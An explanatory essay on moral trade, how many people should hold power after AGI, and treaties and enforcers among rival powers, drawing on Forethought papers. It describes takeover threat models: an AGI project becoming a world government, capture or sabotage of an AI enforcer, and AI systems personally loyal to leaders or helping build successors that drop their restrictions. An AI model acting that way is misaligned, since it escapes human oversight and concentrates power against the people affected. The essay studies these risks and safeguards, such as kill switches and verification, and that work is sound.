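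People on opposite sides of an issue can still trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give all $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. Two star-faring powers could likewise agree to take fleets built only to oppose each other and put them to a use they both value.

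Tomasik imagines a larger conflict between deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them even if most habitats disappear. The two sides are equally strong. If each rates total victory at 100 and defeat at 0, fighting for everything has an expected value of 50 for each side.

Both sides can do better by compromising. The welfarists remove 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that large animals don't depend on. They keep some of every species and add lifelike robots and simulations that don't suffer. The ecologists might consider this about 60 per cent as good as victory, so each side would get 60 per cent of the value of victory for certain. If rivalry reduced both figures in proportion to the resources it wasted, it could waste up to about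 17 per cent of them before the compromise became worse than a lottery that wasted nothing.

The weaker side can also gain from bargaining. In another version, the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning. A standard bargaining rule, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34, instead of 80 and 20.

This compromise works because both sides' values have diminishing returns. The ecologists want variety and majestic animals more than huge numbers of termites, so they can give up the termites with little loss. Rivals with linear values have fewer such concessions to offer, because each cares as much about the last galaxy as about the first.

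Two traders with different values could still gain by producing something they both value. If one wants pleasure and the other wants freedom, they might create minds that are both blissful and free. But Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that two equal traders with linear values can at most double the value they each get this way, even if the shared design is almost perfect for both. A hundredfold gain would require a design that is nearly ideal by the standards of 100 different value systems, and there probably isn't one.

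Similar values can make trade harder. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie and Bob can each probably strike a better deal with Claudia than with each other, because no act of worship can honour both gods.

Linear rivals can also trade raw materials. A faction that needs iron might give stars to one that needs energy and get planets in return. Such trades could be worth a lot, but there is no general reason to expect them to make everyone's share many times more valuable.

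Ord gives an example of a lottery that is a good trade. Two people can each spend an afternoon on their own project, or they can achieve much more by working together on one. Each thinks that helping with the other's project would be slightly worse than working alone. If they toss a coin and both work on the winner's project, each may expect a better result than from working alone. The ten-power lottery has the same structure, except that the gain comes from peace rather than from working together.

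But Ord adds that they can often do better than a coin toss. They could choose one person's project, and that person could compensate the other, for example by redirecting some charitable donations. By the same logic, powers that could save a fifth of all resources by uniting would do better to unite and divide the savings than to gamble for control, provided that each could trust the others to keep the agreement.

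Trust is the main practical obstacle to moral trade. Victoria has to know that Paul has stopped eating meat and that he wasn't about to stop anyway. Contracts can help with the first problem but not much with the second. Distance makes both problems harder. Tomasik calculates that representatives from across the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light-years wide, would need about 110 million years for each round of talks at its centre. He suggests mixing the factions within each galaxy so that they can trade and monitor each other locally.

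Trade can also do harm. Someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat so that others will pay him to stop, which resembles, in a milder form, the extortion that could make a divided future so bad. And a trade only has to improve the world according to the people who make it. Ord thinks most people's moral views are probably close enough to the truth for trade to help overall, but if all the traders are badly wrong, trade could make them very efficient at producing the wrong things.

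### How many people's values matter

The biggest gains from trade come when some people want the whole universe and others are easy to satisfy. Forethought imagines a large group that would be happy with a pleasant society in the Milky Way, and a small group that wants as much well-being as possible everywhere. If the large group keeps the Milky Way and the small group gets every other galaxy, both have nearly everything they want.

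Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* turns this into a model of how many people should share power after AI has transformed the economy. It has three types of *powerholder*, meaning someone whose values help to decide how resources are used:

- Committed altruists, whom Forethought calls "bodhisattvas", want to fill as much of the universe as possible with many kinds of flourishing beings.
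- Rivals want just as many resources for something incompatible, such as untouched wilderness in space or societies of their own copies.
- Easygoing holders want a good life for people in the Milky Way and care little about anything further away.

In the model, the powerholders buy space resources at auction. The easygoing ones bid up the price of the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, while the altruists and rivals divide the distant galaxies, which are cheap. Only what the altruists do with those distant galaxies counts towards the future's value. If there are three altruists and one rival, the future achieves three-quarters of its possible value.

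Suppose one person in 10,000 is an altruist and one in 10,000 is a rival. With *N* powerholders chosen at random, the chance that at least one belongs to either group is 1 − 0.9998ᴺ. When anyone does, altruists get half of the distant resources on average. The expected share of possible value is therefore

0.5 × (1 − 0.9998ᴺ)

The expected value is 0.0001 with one powerholder, 0.01 with 100, 0.43 with 10,000 and 0.5 with a million. Sharing power among a million people is therefore about 5,000 times as good as giving it all to one of them at random, even though value is linear throughout.

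This is consistent with the lottery argument. If every powerholder were either an altruist or a rival, and the two were equally common, one random ruler would be worth 0.5 on average, the same as a million sharing power. Sharing power does better because most powerholders are easygoing and would let altruists have the distant galaxies in exchange for very little. If one easygoing person rules alone, no altruist has the power to make that deal.

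Sharing power can therefore multiply the expected value by at most one divided by the proportion of people who want vast resources. In the example, that proportion is one in 5,000. If it were one in ten, sharing power could make the future at most ten times as good, and most of that gain would come from having about ten powerholders.

One in ten may be the more realistic figure. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought makes a rough guess that if one person in *N* has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about ten in *N* of the people with roughly linear preferences of any kind. If one person in 10,000 is an altruist, this implies that about a tenth of people have linear preferences. The best that sharing power can achieve is then 0.001, which is ten times the 0.0001 for one random ruler but still far below 0.5. A divided order that achieved this best case could waste nearly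 90 per cent of its resources and still do as well as the random ruler.

More people may also come to want vast resources once they have everything else, or once advice from powerful AI persuades them that more happiness is always better. With each new rival, the altruists would have to trade more for the distant galaxies and would get a smaller share.

The frequency of altruists is just as uncertain. Forethought estimates it by multiplying three guesses. Between 0.1 and 50 per cent of people might be committed enough to use most of their resources to do good as they see it. Of those, between 10 and 50 per cent might reflect in the right way, and between 1 and 100 per cent of the people who do might have started with the right moral intuitions. The result ranges from one person in a million to one in four.

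The model also assumes that a sole ruler who has no use for distant galaxies won't let anyone else have them. But he might give them away, like the selfish ruler who kept a billion star systems and devoted the rest to moral causes. Bostrom and colleagues give a similar example, in which a government cares mostly about cheap meat but a little about animals, so it discourages factory farming once the country is rich enough.

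### Goods that everyone values a little

Many people who all share some values can also achieve more than a single ruler could. Forethought uses the term *moral public good* for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Everyone who cares about such a good benefits from it, whether or not they paid for it.

Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each most wants to fill it with copies of themselves, but also places a small value on happy civilisations, wherever they are. A galaxy of their own copies is worth 1 to them, a galaxy of happy civilisations is worth 0.001, and other people's copies are worth nothing. If everyone acts alone, they all make copies of themselves and each gets a value of 1. If they all agree to create happy civilisations instead, each gets 0.001 from each of a million galaxies, for a total of 1,000.

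With these preferences, the agreement is worth making only if at least 1,000 people take part. One person who owned all million galaxies would fill every one with copies of himself. Everyone in this example has linear values, and moral public goods offer such people much larger gains than other moral trades do.

Forethought gives another example that includes basic needs. Ten billion people share $100 trillion, and each person's satisfaction is

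√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

where *x* is what they spend on their own basic goods, *y* is what they spend on copies of themselves, and *g* is what everyone together spends on the shared good. An extra dollar spent on copies adds 0.025, while a dollar spent on the shared good adds almost nothing. But if all ten billion people match that dollar, it adds 0.05, which is twice as much as the copies.

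| Who decides | Basic goods | Copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Spreading power achieves nothing here unless people can also cooperate. Cooperation is difficult because each person would be even better off if they kept their own galaxy for copies of themselves while everyone else devoted resources to happy civilisations.

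Contracts may not solve the problem. If the agreement takes effect only when everyone signs, one stubborn person can block it. If it needs only 90 per cent of people, each person can refuse and hope that enough others will sign. With very advanced technology, someone might alter their own mind to stop caring about the shared good, and nobody could then persuade them to contribute to it.

Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely among voters, under a government that can tax people to fund goods they vote for. It opposes dividing power among millions of independent states that nobody can compel to contribute.

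But a government could tax people to fund the wrong things. Most voters might want to punish wrongdoers excessively or keep vast regions of space empty, and private projects might have been better than either. Voters may also prefer to cooperate within a narrower group. Someone who values benefits to their own nation 100 times as much as benefits to everyone would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide. If power were divided among nations, each might fund its own national glory very efficiently.

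The advantage of sharing power also depends on people's preferences. Suppose each person keeps one unit of resources and gives the rest to the shared good. A million people would then keep a million units, leaving less for the shared good than a single ruler who keeps one. With other kinds of diminishing preferences, a million people fund more of the shared good than a lone ruler if they can act together, and less if they can't. If people give a fixed share of their income to good causes, as many seem to do today, the total given doesn't depend on how power is distributed or whether people can cooperate.

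Forethought also considers *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, the idea that a person's choice is evidence about what similar minds choose in distant parts of the universe, even if no signal can pass between them. A dictator who gave up some of his copies for a widely shared good could take this as evidence that a huge number of similar minds were doing the same. If this reasoning is sound, even a single ruler might have enough reason to fund shared goods. Whether he did would depend on his view of rational choice and on how closely he thought those minds resembled his own.

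### Whether disagreement improves people's values

The argument so far treats people's values as fixed, but values can improve. If careful thought led everyone to the same correct view and made them want to act on it, one ruler could do as well as a million people. Forethought's MacAskill and Moorhouse were surprised by how many readers of their drafts believed something like this, but they doubt it. Long reflection could move people's values apart, just as two people who set out from the same place in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

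Other powerful people may help a ruler think better, because a dictator whose friends and advisers all depend on him may hear only agreement. Forethought expects most of this problem to disappear with between 10 and 100 powerholders, as long as they disagree and talk to each other.

Having more powerholders may help preserve rare moral insights. Suppose nearly everyone thinks that only conscious experience matters, but something else matters too. A person with an unusual moral view could use powerful AI to develop the best case for it and persuade the others. But one powerholder might order their AI systems to examine every known moral view and invent millions of new ones, which would make individual advocates unnecessary. Forethought guesses that between one person in ten and one in 10,000 would do this, so having more than about 10,000 powerholders would add little.

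### The danger of one destroyer

Having more powerholders also makes it more likely that at least one wants to ruin everything. In the model, a *destroyer* is anyone whose presence reduces the value of the future to zero. A destroyer might start a race that burns up most of the universe, or set off *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical process in which empty space collapses into a different state and destroys everything the collapse reaches.

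The table shows the average share of possible value for different numbers of powerholders, with altruists and rivals still at one in 10,000 each.

| Powerholders | No destroyers | One destroyer per million people | One destroyer per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Adding one more person risks very little when there are few powerholders, because there is probably no altruist among them yet, but once there are many, there probably already is one, and the next person might be a destroyer. Forethought's "wild guess" is that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people are destroyers. On that guess, the best number of powerholders is about 10,000.

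Forethought considers destroyers less important than the other effects because it thinks one person is fairly unlikely to be able to ruin everything. The others would probably see the danger coming, and could refuse to let a suspect leave the solar system without a verifiable commitment. Across all the models, Forethought estimates that the best number is between 10,000 and a million.

This range is for powerholders who differ from one another as much as people chosen at random from everyone alive today. The members of a small group that seizes power are usually much more alike, because they often come from the same company, party or family. A hundred officials who all rose through one party might count as only a few people in the model.

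The range also leaves out the unfairness of concentrating power, the crimes people commit to get it and the kinds of people who succeed. Forethought thinks these considerations favour sharing power more widely, as would the correct moral view if it held that value has diminishing returns. Its best guess for the ideal number of powerholders is therefore higher than the models imply. It also warns that the figures depend heavily on guesses about hard-to-estimate quantities. The more dependable finding is that going from one powerholder to thousands could matter much more than going from thousands to billions.

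### Many values under one authority

None of these models requires the powerholders to have separate armies. The number of people whose values count is different from the number of independent powers. A world republic could give each of a million people control over a share of the endowment and protect them all with a single police force. A hundred independent powers could all follow one founder's creed and so have no more moral diversity than one dictator.

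The difference is large in the model of altruists and rivals. The table leaves out destroyers and assumes that separate powers waste 20 per cent of their resources.

| Arrangement | People whose values count | Average share of possible value |
|---|---|---|
| One power with one ruler | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Five powers with one ruler each | 5 | 0.0004 |
| Five powers with many powerholders | 1,000,000 in total | 0.4 |
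| One power with many powerholders | 1,000,000 | 0.5 |

Five dictators are four times as good as one, but both arrangements lose nearly everything. A world republic with a million powerholders does better than either. It also does better than five republics with a million powerholders between them, because it avoids the waste. A single authority could also more easily stop a destroyer and collect taxes for goods that everyone values. Trade, public goods and better reflection are therefore reasons to share control of resources widely, but not to divide a civilisation into rival powers.

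One advantage of separate armies is that they make it harder for anyone to take everyone else's share. In a world republic, people keep their shares only as long as the authority lets them. A majority could also vote to ban things that a minority values highly, and the minority would have nowhere else to go.

In this example, the united republic is worth 0.5 if it stays diverse and almost nothing if it falls under one ruler, while the five separate republics are worth 0.4. Assuming the five would certainly stay diverse, uniting them is worthwhile only if the chance of a takeover is below 20 per cent. If conflict wasted three per cent instead of 20, the chance would have to be below three per cent. These break-even probabilities are the same as in the original formula for a near-total loss, but the relevant risk is now that a diverse union will become a dictatorship.

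## Arrangements that end war without settling everything else

The five republics in that comparison could either unite or stay apart and keep wasting a fifth of their resources. Real powers might have other options. They could agree who gets which stars and keep their own governments, build a police force whose only job is to stop wars, or unite for thirty years and then decide again.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that several powers without an agreement would waste ten per cent of their resources, six per cent on racing to claim star systems and four per cent on arms and guards. Full unification would end this waste but make a flawed lock-in, with a severity of 0.99, ten percentage points more likely. The expected loss of 9.9 points would almost cancel the gain of ten, so an arrangement that saved most of the ten points and added little risk would be better than either unity or rivalry.

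### Dividing the resources before anyone has won

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources shortly before an intelligence explosion. One of them will gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, and end up with 10,000 units, while the other will fall to 1. Each thinks it has an even chance of being the winner. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each.

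Forethought assumes that both powers have logarithmic preferences, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. In base-10 logarithms, 10,000 units are worth 4 and one unit is worth 0, so the gamble is worth 2 on average. A guaranteed 100 units is also worth 2, and the deal offers 5,000. Each power would therefore accept the deal even if arms and disputes wasted up to 98 per cent of its share, because at least 100 units would be left.

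A power with linear preferences would choose differently. The gamble gives it 5,000.5 units on average, so if the contest for supremacy wasted nothing, it would rather gamble than accept a deal that wasted any of its share. It would accept the deal only if the contest wasted more than the deal did, which is quite possible if the contest is a war.

The deal also becomes harder to reach as one side pulls ahead.

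| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Units left over to bargain about |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 879 |

Some deal is always possible in this model, but the leader will refuse an even split once its chance of winning passes about 92 per cent. Forethought therefore favours making a deal early. If the odds are even today and next year's news will move them to 90 to 10 for one side or the other, waiting a year cuts the amount to bargain over from 9,800 units to 6,016. The trailing side has the most reason to hurry. The leader might do better by holding out, but its rival can offer it a larger share for signing now.

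The odds could change quickly. In a November 2026 Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed how SpaceX could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity, and whether it might use this lead to keep rivals out of space.

The model also assumes that both powers agree on the odds. If each is 95 per cent sure that it would win, each will demand at least 6,310 units, but there are only 10,000 to share. Two overconfident powers may therefore fight even though both have much to lose.

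If the deal holds, it removes the reason to race, which saves six of the ten points in the example. The powers keep their arms, so they go on wasting the other four. Because every power still has rivals, lock-in is no more likely than in any other divided future, and less likely than after a contest that one side wins. Forethought adds that even two systems leave room for comparison, competition and moral trade.

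finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026) is a forum post on the same paper. One reader, OscarD, was less hopeful about two camps in space. He thought they might still fight, threaten each other or burn up the resources they were competing for. He would prefer the two powers to build one superintelligence together and give each side some influence over its decisions. That would be a full unified order, and its *p* would depend on how well the builders chose its values.

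### Making the agreement hold

Great powers have no higher court to appeal to. Once one is confident it could take everything, sanctions and a bad reputation will not restrain it.

One safeguard is for the powers to grow at the same pace and punish small breaches as they happen. Suppose cheating gains a power ten units at once, and retaliation then takes away one unit every year. Cheating leaves the power worse off if it values each year's benefits at more than about 91 per cent of the previous year's. Nuclear treaties such as SALT and START relied on satellites and inspectors to catch breaches. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that each side stayed vulnerable to retaliation.

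The threat of retaliation won't deter a power that can win everything with a single breach. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on controls built into AI hardware, points out that near-real-time checks would force a cheat to act very fast, perhaps within hours. But powers ten light-years apart would learn of a breach ten years late, and their response would take at least ten more years to arrive. Balanced growth is therefore most promising while the powers still share a solar system, unless defences are so strong that a twenty-year head start makes no difference.

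A power could also bind itself by putting an AI in charge of retaliation, with orders to respond to a breach even when responding no longer does any good. It could install another that would damage its own side if its leaders broke the deal. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes a milder option, AI agents that obey every order except those that would breach a chosen treaty.

The other side then has to check that the machines work this way. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why this would be difficult. Inspectors would have to establish that the AI systems they know about can't or won't help with an attack, and that no others are hidden. An AI that refuses to design weapons might still make discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help build a successor that doesn't refuse.

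*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it can support treaties but also enable extortion. If a machine can guarantee that a treaty breach will be punished, a similar machine could guarantee that a threat will be carried out. The technology that lowers conflict waste could therefore raise *x*, the term for losses from threats and eroded values.

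The powers could go further and build a separate enforcer together. Forethought describes an impartial military force controlled by AI systems that both sides helped design. The online post *freeing thucydides* argues that rival states have always lacked such an enforcer. The American states handed their military power to a federal government they had created, but rival great powers have never trusted a global institution enough to do the same.

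Whether the enforcer is a unified order depends on who can overrule it. Suppose two powers have six units of military strength each and the enforcer has ten. It can defeat either power alone, but together they can defeat it, so it only arbitrates between rivals. If it has twenty units, or if both powers have disarmed, they can't remove it. It then fits Bostrom's definition of a singleton, even if it has few rules, provided it can stop any new threat to its supremacy and controls the division of territory. *freeing thucydides* accepts this and calls the result a singleton.

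An enforcer strong enough to defeat everyone is also a very tempting target for capture. Forethought gives this as a reason why a treaty-enforcing world police has never been feasible, but thinks capture could be much less of a worry with AI in control, because the two sides could in principle make the AI's motives tamper-proof and easy to check. *freeing thucydides* is more cautious, warning that someone could subtly sabotage an AI that both sides had trained, and that the two sides would need to verify every verification method. It still argues that leaders don't need certainty, only a better prospect than a pre-emptive war or falling hopelessly behind.

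That reply explains why leaders might sign, but it doesn't make capture unlikely. If there is a three per cent chance that one faction secretly controls the enforcer and would impose bad values, *p* should include those three percentage points.

### An authority that only keeps the peace

The enforcer could have very few rules, such as bans on attacking a neighbour, seizing a star system that someone else has claimed, or building a weapon that could kill everyone. Bostrom's almost undetectable machine would be an enforcer of this kind.

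Such an authority would end the race and let the powers disarm. If it needed one per cent of all resources for its own forces, it would save nine of the ten percentage points in the example.

But a ban on aggression protects every border, including those of the worst regimes, so it has the same effect as defence-dominance. The authority would have stopped Hitler from invading Poland and anyone else from invading Germany to remove him. People could still leave a bad state, if its rulers let them, or point to a neighbour that was doing better. If these peaceful influences account for half of the corrections that rivals make, the ban adds five percentage points to each power's chance of a flawed lock-in, compared with ten under full unification.

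The table gives the value of each arrangement in the example. It leaves out any lock-in risk that exists under all of them.

| Arrangement | Resources lost to conflict or enforcement | Added lock-in risk | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10% | none | 0.90 |
| Agreed shares, each power keeps its arms | 4% | none | 0.96 |
| Agreed shares and an enforcer | 1% | 5 points | 0.94 |
| Full unification | 0% | 10 points | 0.90 |

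Agreed shares do best only if the agreement lasts without an enforcer. If the agreement has more than about a one in three chance of collapsing into ordinary rivalry at the start, the powers would do better to add an enforcer. Adding one would also be more attractive if distance already made conquest impossible, because a ban on invasion would then add almost nothing to *p*.

A ban on attacks, like strong defences, would ease the pressure on each power to copy its most ruthless neighbour. One reader of *freeing thucydides* argued that deals would make natural selection much weaker than deliberate choice, and so make futures like Hanson's wildfire less likely.

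Extortion that a faction carries out on its own territory would remain a problem. To stop it, the authority would have to inspect the faction's planets and decide what counts as torture.

A thin authority could grow in this way, through one sensible rule after another. *freeing thucydides* expects small agreements to ratchet towards comprehensive ones, perhaps very quickly, because everyone would rather settle the balance of power than leave it open to challenge. The parties might then extend the agreement to culture and the spread of ideas, if they wanted to fix those too.

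Bostrom replies, in part, that it is a mistake to assume a unified order would share the habits of large human bureaucracies, such as micromanaging and expanding their own powers. Some would, but others might not, for example if they were run by a machine with no drive to expand its powers.

The remaining problem is who can change the machine's rules. If people can add to them, the authority can grow even though the machine has no ambitions. If nobody can change them, a mistake becomes permanent, as in the republic whose constitution treated digital minds as tools. Patell and Guest raise a similar worry about AI systems that pass their restrictions on to every successor. This method could preserve malicious principles as effectively as respect for other countries' sovereignty.

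One compromise would require every power's consent for a new rule but only a two-thirds majority to repeal an old one. The authority would then tend to shrink. But two-thirds of the powers could also repeal the ban on aggression and attack the rest, so the ban would need stronger protection than the other rules.

### A world government with an end date

Humanity may also get a world government before anyone has designed one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government if AI then improves very rapidly. The project's governing board would decide whom the AI obeys. With a large enough lead, the project might soon be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm every other state and take control of resources in space. The board could choose to give this power away, but nobody could force it to.

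Forethought would prefer a group of democracies to run the project together under an interim agreement, and to negotiate a permanent one after a fixed number of years. This would give people more time to think about how to govern the world, with advanced AI to help them. *How to Make the Future Better* cites Thomas Jefferson's argument for temporary laws. He held that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living.

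The main precedent is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States and its allies set it up in 1964, two years after Congress voted for a global system. The United States held 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent. Important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. In return for these favourable terms, the United States promised to renegotiate. Talks began in 1969, and the permanent agreement of 1973 capped its share at 40 per cent.

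Intelsat shows that a dominant country can agree to give up some of its power and then honor the agreement. But all the parties expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States was giving up influence it would probably have lost anyway. A country whose lead in AI was growing would have less reason to do the same. The American negotiators also tried to prolong the interim terms for as long as they could.

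On a cosmic scale, thirty years of peace would save almost none of *w*. A temporary government is valuable mainly because it could prevent a fatal war in the dangerous period before people settle other stars. It could also delay the race to settle them. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that new space laws could require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims anything there.

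The main contribution to *p* is the risk that the interim government refuses to leave office. It could use its first term to secure a second and so reach lock-in escape velocity. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) gives a very simple model of this risk. If each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to be an autocrat, a project under one leader has a 20 per cent chance of turning autocratic. If four leaders would all have to conspire, the chance is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent.

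In the model, each leader turns bad independently of the others. Ebenezer Dukakis, replying to MacAskill and Hadshar, pointed out that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their own compatriots, so the same movement could win power in several countries. Suppose that a tenth of the time, such a movement raises each leader's chance of being an autocrat to 90 per cent, and that each leader's average chance is still 20 per cent. The chance that all four are autocrats is then about 6.6 per cent, roughly forty times what it would be if they turned bad independently.

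The voting rules matter as much as the number of members. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty that has nine founding members and gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes, so one autocrat in Washington could win every ordinary vote. Major decisions, such as which principles the AI must follow, need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six founders. Autocrats could control these decisions only if the United States and at least five of the other eight founders were autocracies at the same time. If each founder independently had a 20 per cent chance of becoming an autocracy, the chance of this would be about 0.2 per cent.

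A government that controlled the machines might ignore the votes. The draft therefore spreads the data centres across the founding countries and gives the leaders of each one access to kill switches. If technically possible, each country would also hold part of the encrypted AI model, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could run it.

Fixed voting shares also prevent a race to create voters. Under one person, one vote, a country could win control after AGI by multiplying its population with digital citizens or with children whom robots raise. One vote per country would give about 100 small countries each at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Fixed and weighted shares avoid both problems at first, but they could become very unfair as populations change. Forethought admits this tension, and an end date at least gives people a chance to correct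 the shares.

End dates can cause races of their own. Forethought warns that as an agreement nears its expiry, each party may rush to gain the strongest position for the next negotiation, and the agreement may collapse early. If every power is free to act alone when talks fail, the strongest may want them to fail. If the old terms continue instead, whoever benefits from them can block any replacement.

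Negotiators can reduce the problem by settling some of the later terms in advance. Intelsat's interim agreement required the permanent one to protect members' investments and to give every party a say in policy. The parties to the 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because they didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be, and Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible. But nobody could win control of the world through a review of the Antarctic Treaty, so it is weak evidence that the same method would work for a world government.

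### Promises to outsiders

A coalition that might become a world government would frighten those outside it. Forethought expects outsiders to consider stealing its AI, neglecting safety to catch up, or bombing its data centres. The draft treaty therefore offers countries that stay out of the race a share of the profits, access to AI and a promise to respect their sovereignty.

Patell and Guest give two reasons why outsiders might not believe such a promise. A penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country whose economy has grown a thousandfold, and the leaders who made the promise may change their minds or lose office. Making large sacrifices to show good faith doesn't solve this, because a state that planned to crush its rivals would willingly make the same sacrifices to avoid an early attack.

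It might help if a third party held something that the dominant power would lose by breaking its word. For example, the power could keep many of its AI chips in a neutral country and use them remotely, and the neutral country could destroy them if the power attacked anyone. But a power strong enough to crush its rivals might also be able to seize the chips. It would have to strike its rivals and the neutral country at once, which is harder but perhaps not hard enough to deter it. Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that can fire only at an aggressor, though these would require technology that doesn't exist yet.

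Outsiders don't need complete reassurance, however. Suppose a country thinks the coalition has a 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and a 40 per cent chance of destroying the country if it does. Waiting then carries a 20 per cent risk of destruction. If attacking now carries a 15 per cent risk, it looks safer. Promises that lowered the 40 per cent to 25 per cent would cut the risk from waiting to 12.5 per cent, and the country would be better off keeping the peace.

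### Agreeing before people know enough

Any lasting agreement that people make early will reflect what they do not yet understand. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about stock markets, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought worries that people could sell their claims to the stars in the same way.

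Early deals also favour whoever is in power when the parties sign. *freeing thucydides* warns that if AI systems are loyal to political leaders personally, those leaders could take everything from everyone else and make the arrangement permanent. Five dictators who agreed never to fight would save all the resources war would have wasted, but could spend them on themselves for billions of years.

Forethought suggests several safeguards, such as cancelling deals that were clearly unwise given what people knew at the time, or limiting the share of future resources anyone can commit. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to finm, proposed that the parties agree only on general principles and let wiser successors work out the details. His approach leaves more room to correct mistakes, but each side has to trust the successors to interpret the principles fairly.

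A limited deal can still provide a lot of security. Suppose the two powers in Forethought's example guarantee each other only 500 of the 10,000 units and leave the other 9,000 unsettled. At worst, one of them later takes all 9,000, ending up with 9,500 units to the other's 500. For a power with logarithmic preferences, an even chance of either result is worth as much as a certain 2,179 units, compared with 100 without a deal. On a logarithmic scale, that is nearly four-fifths of the gain from splitting everything evenly.
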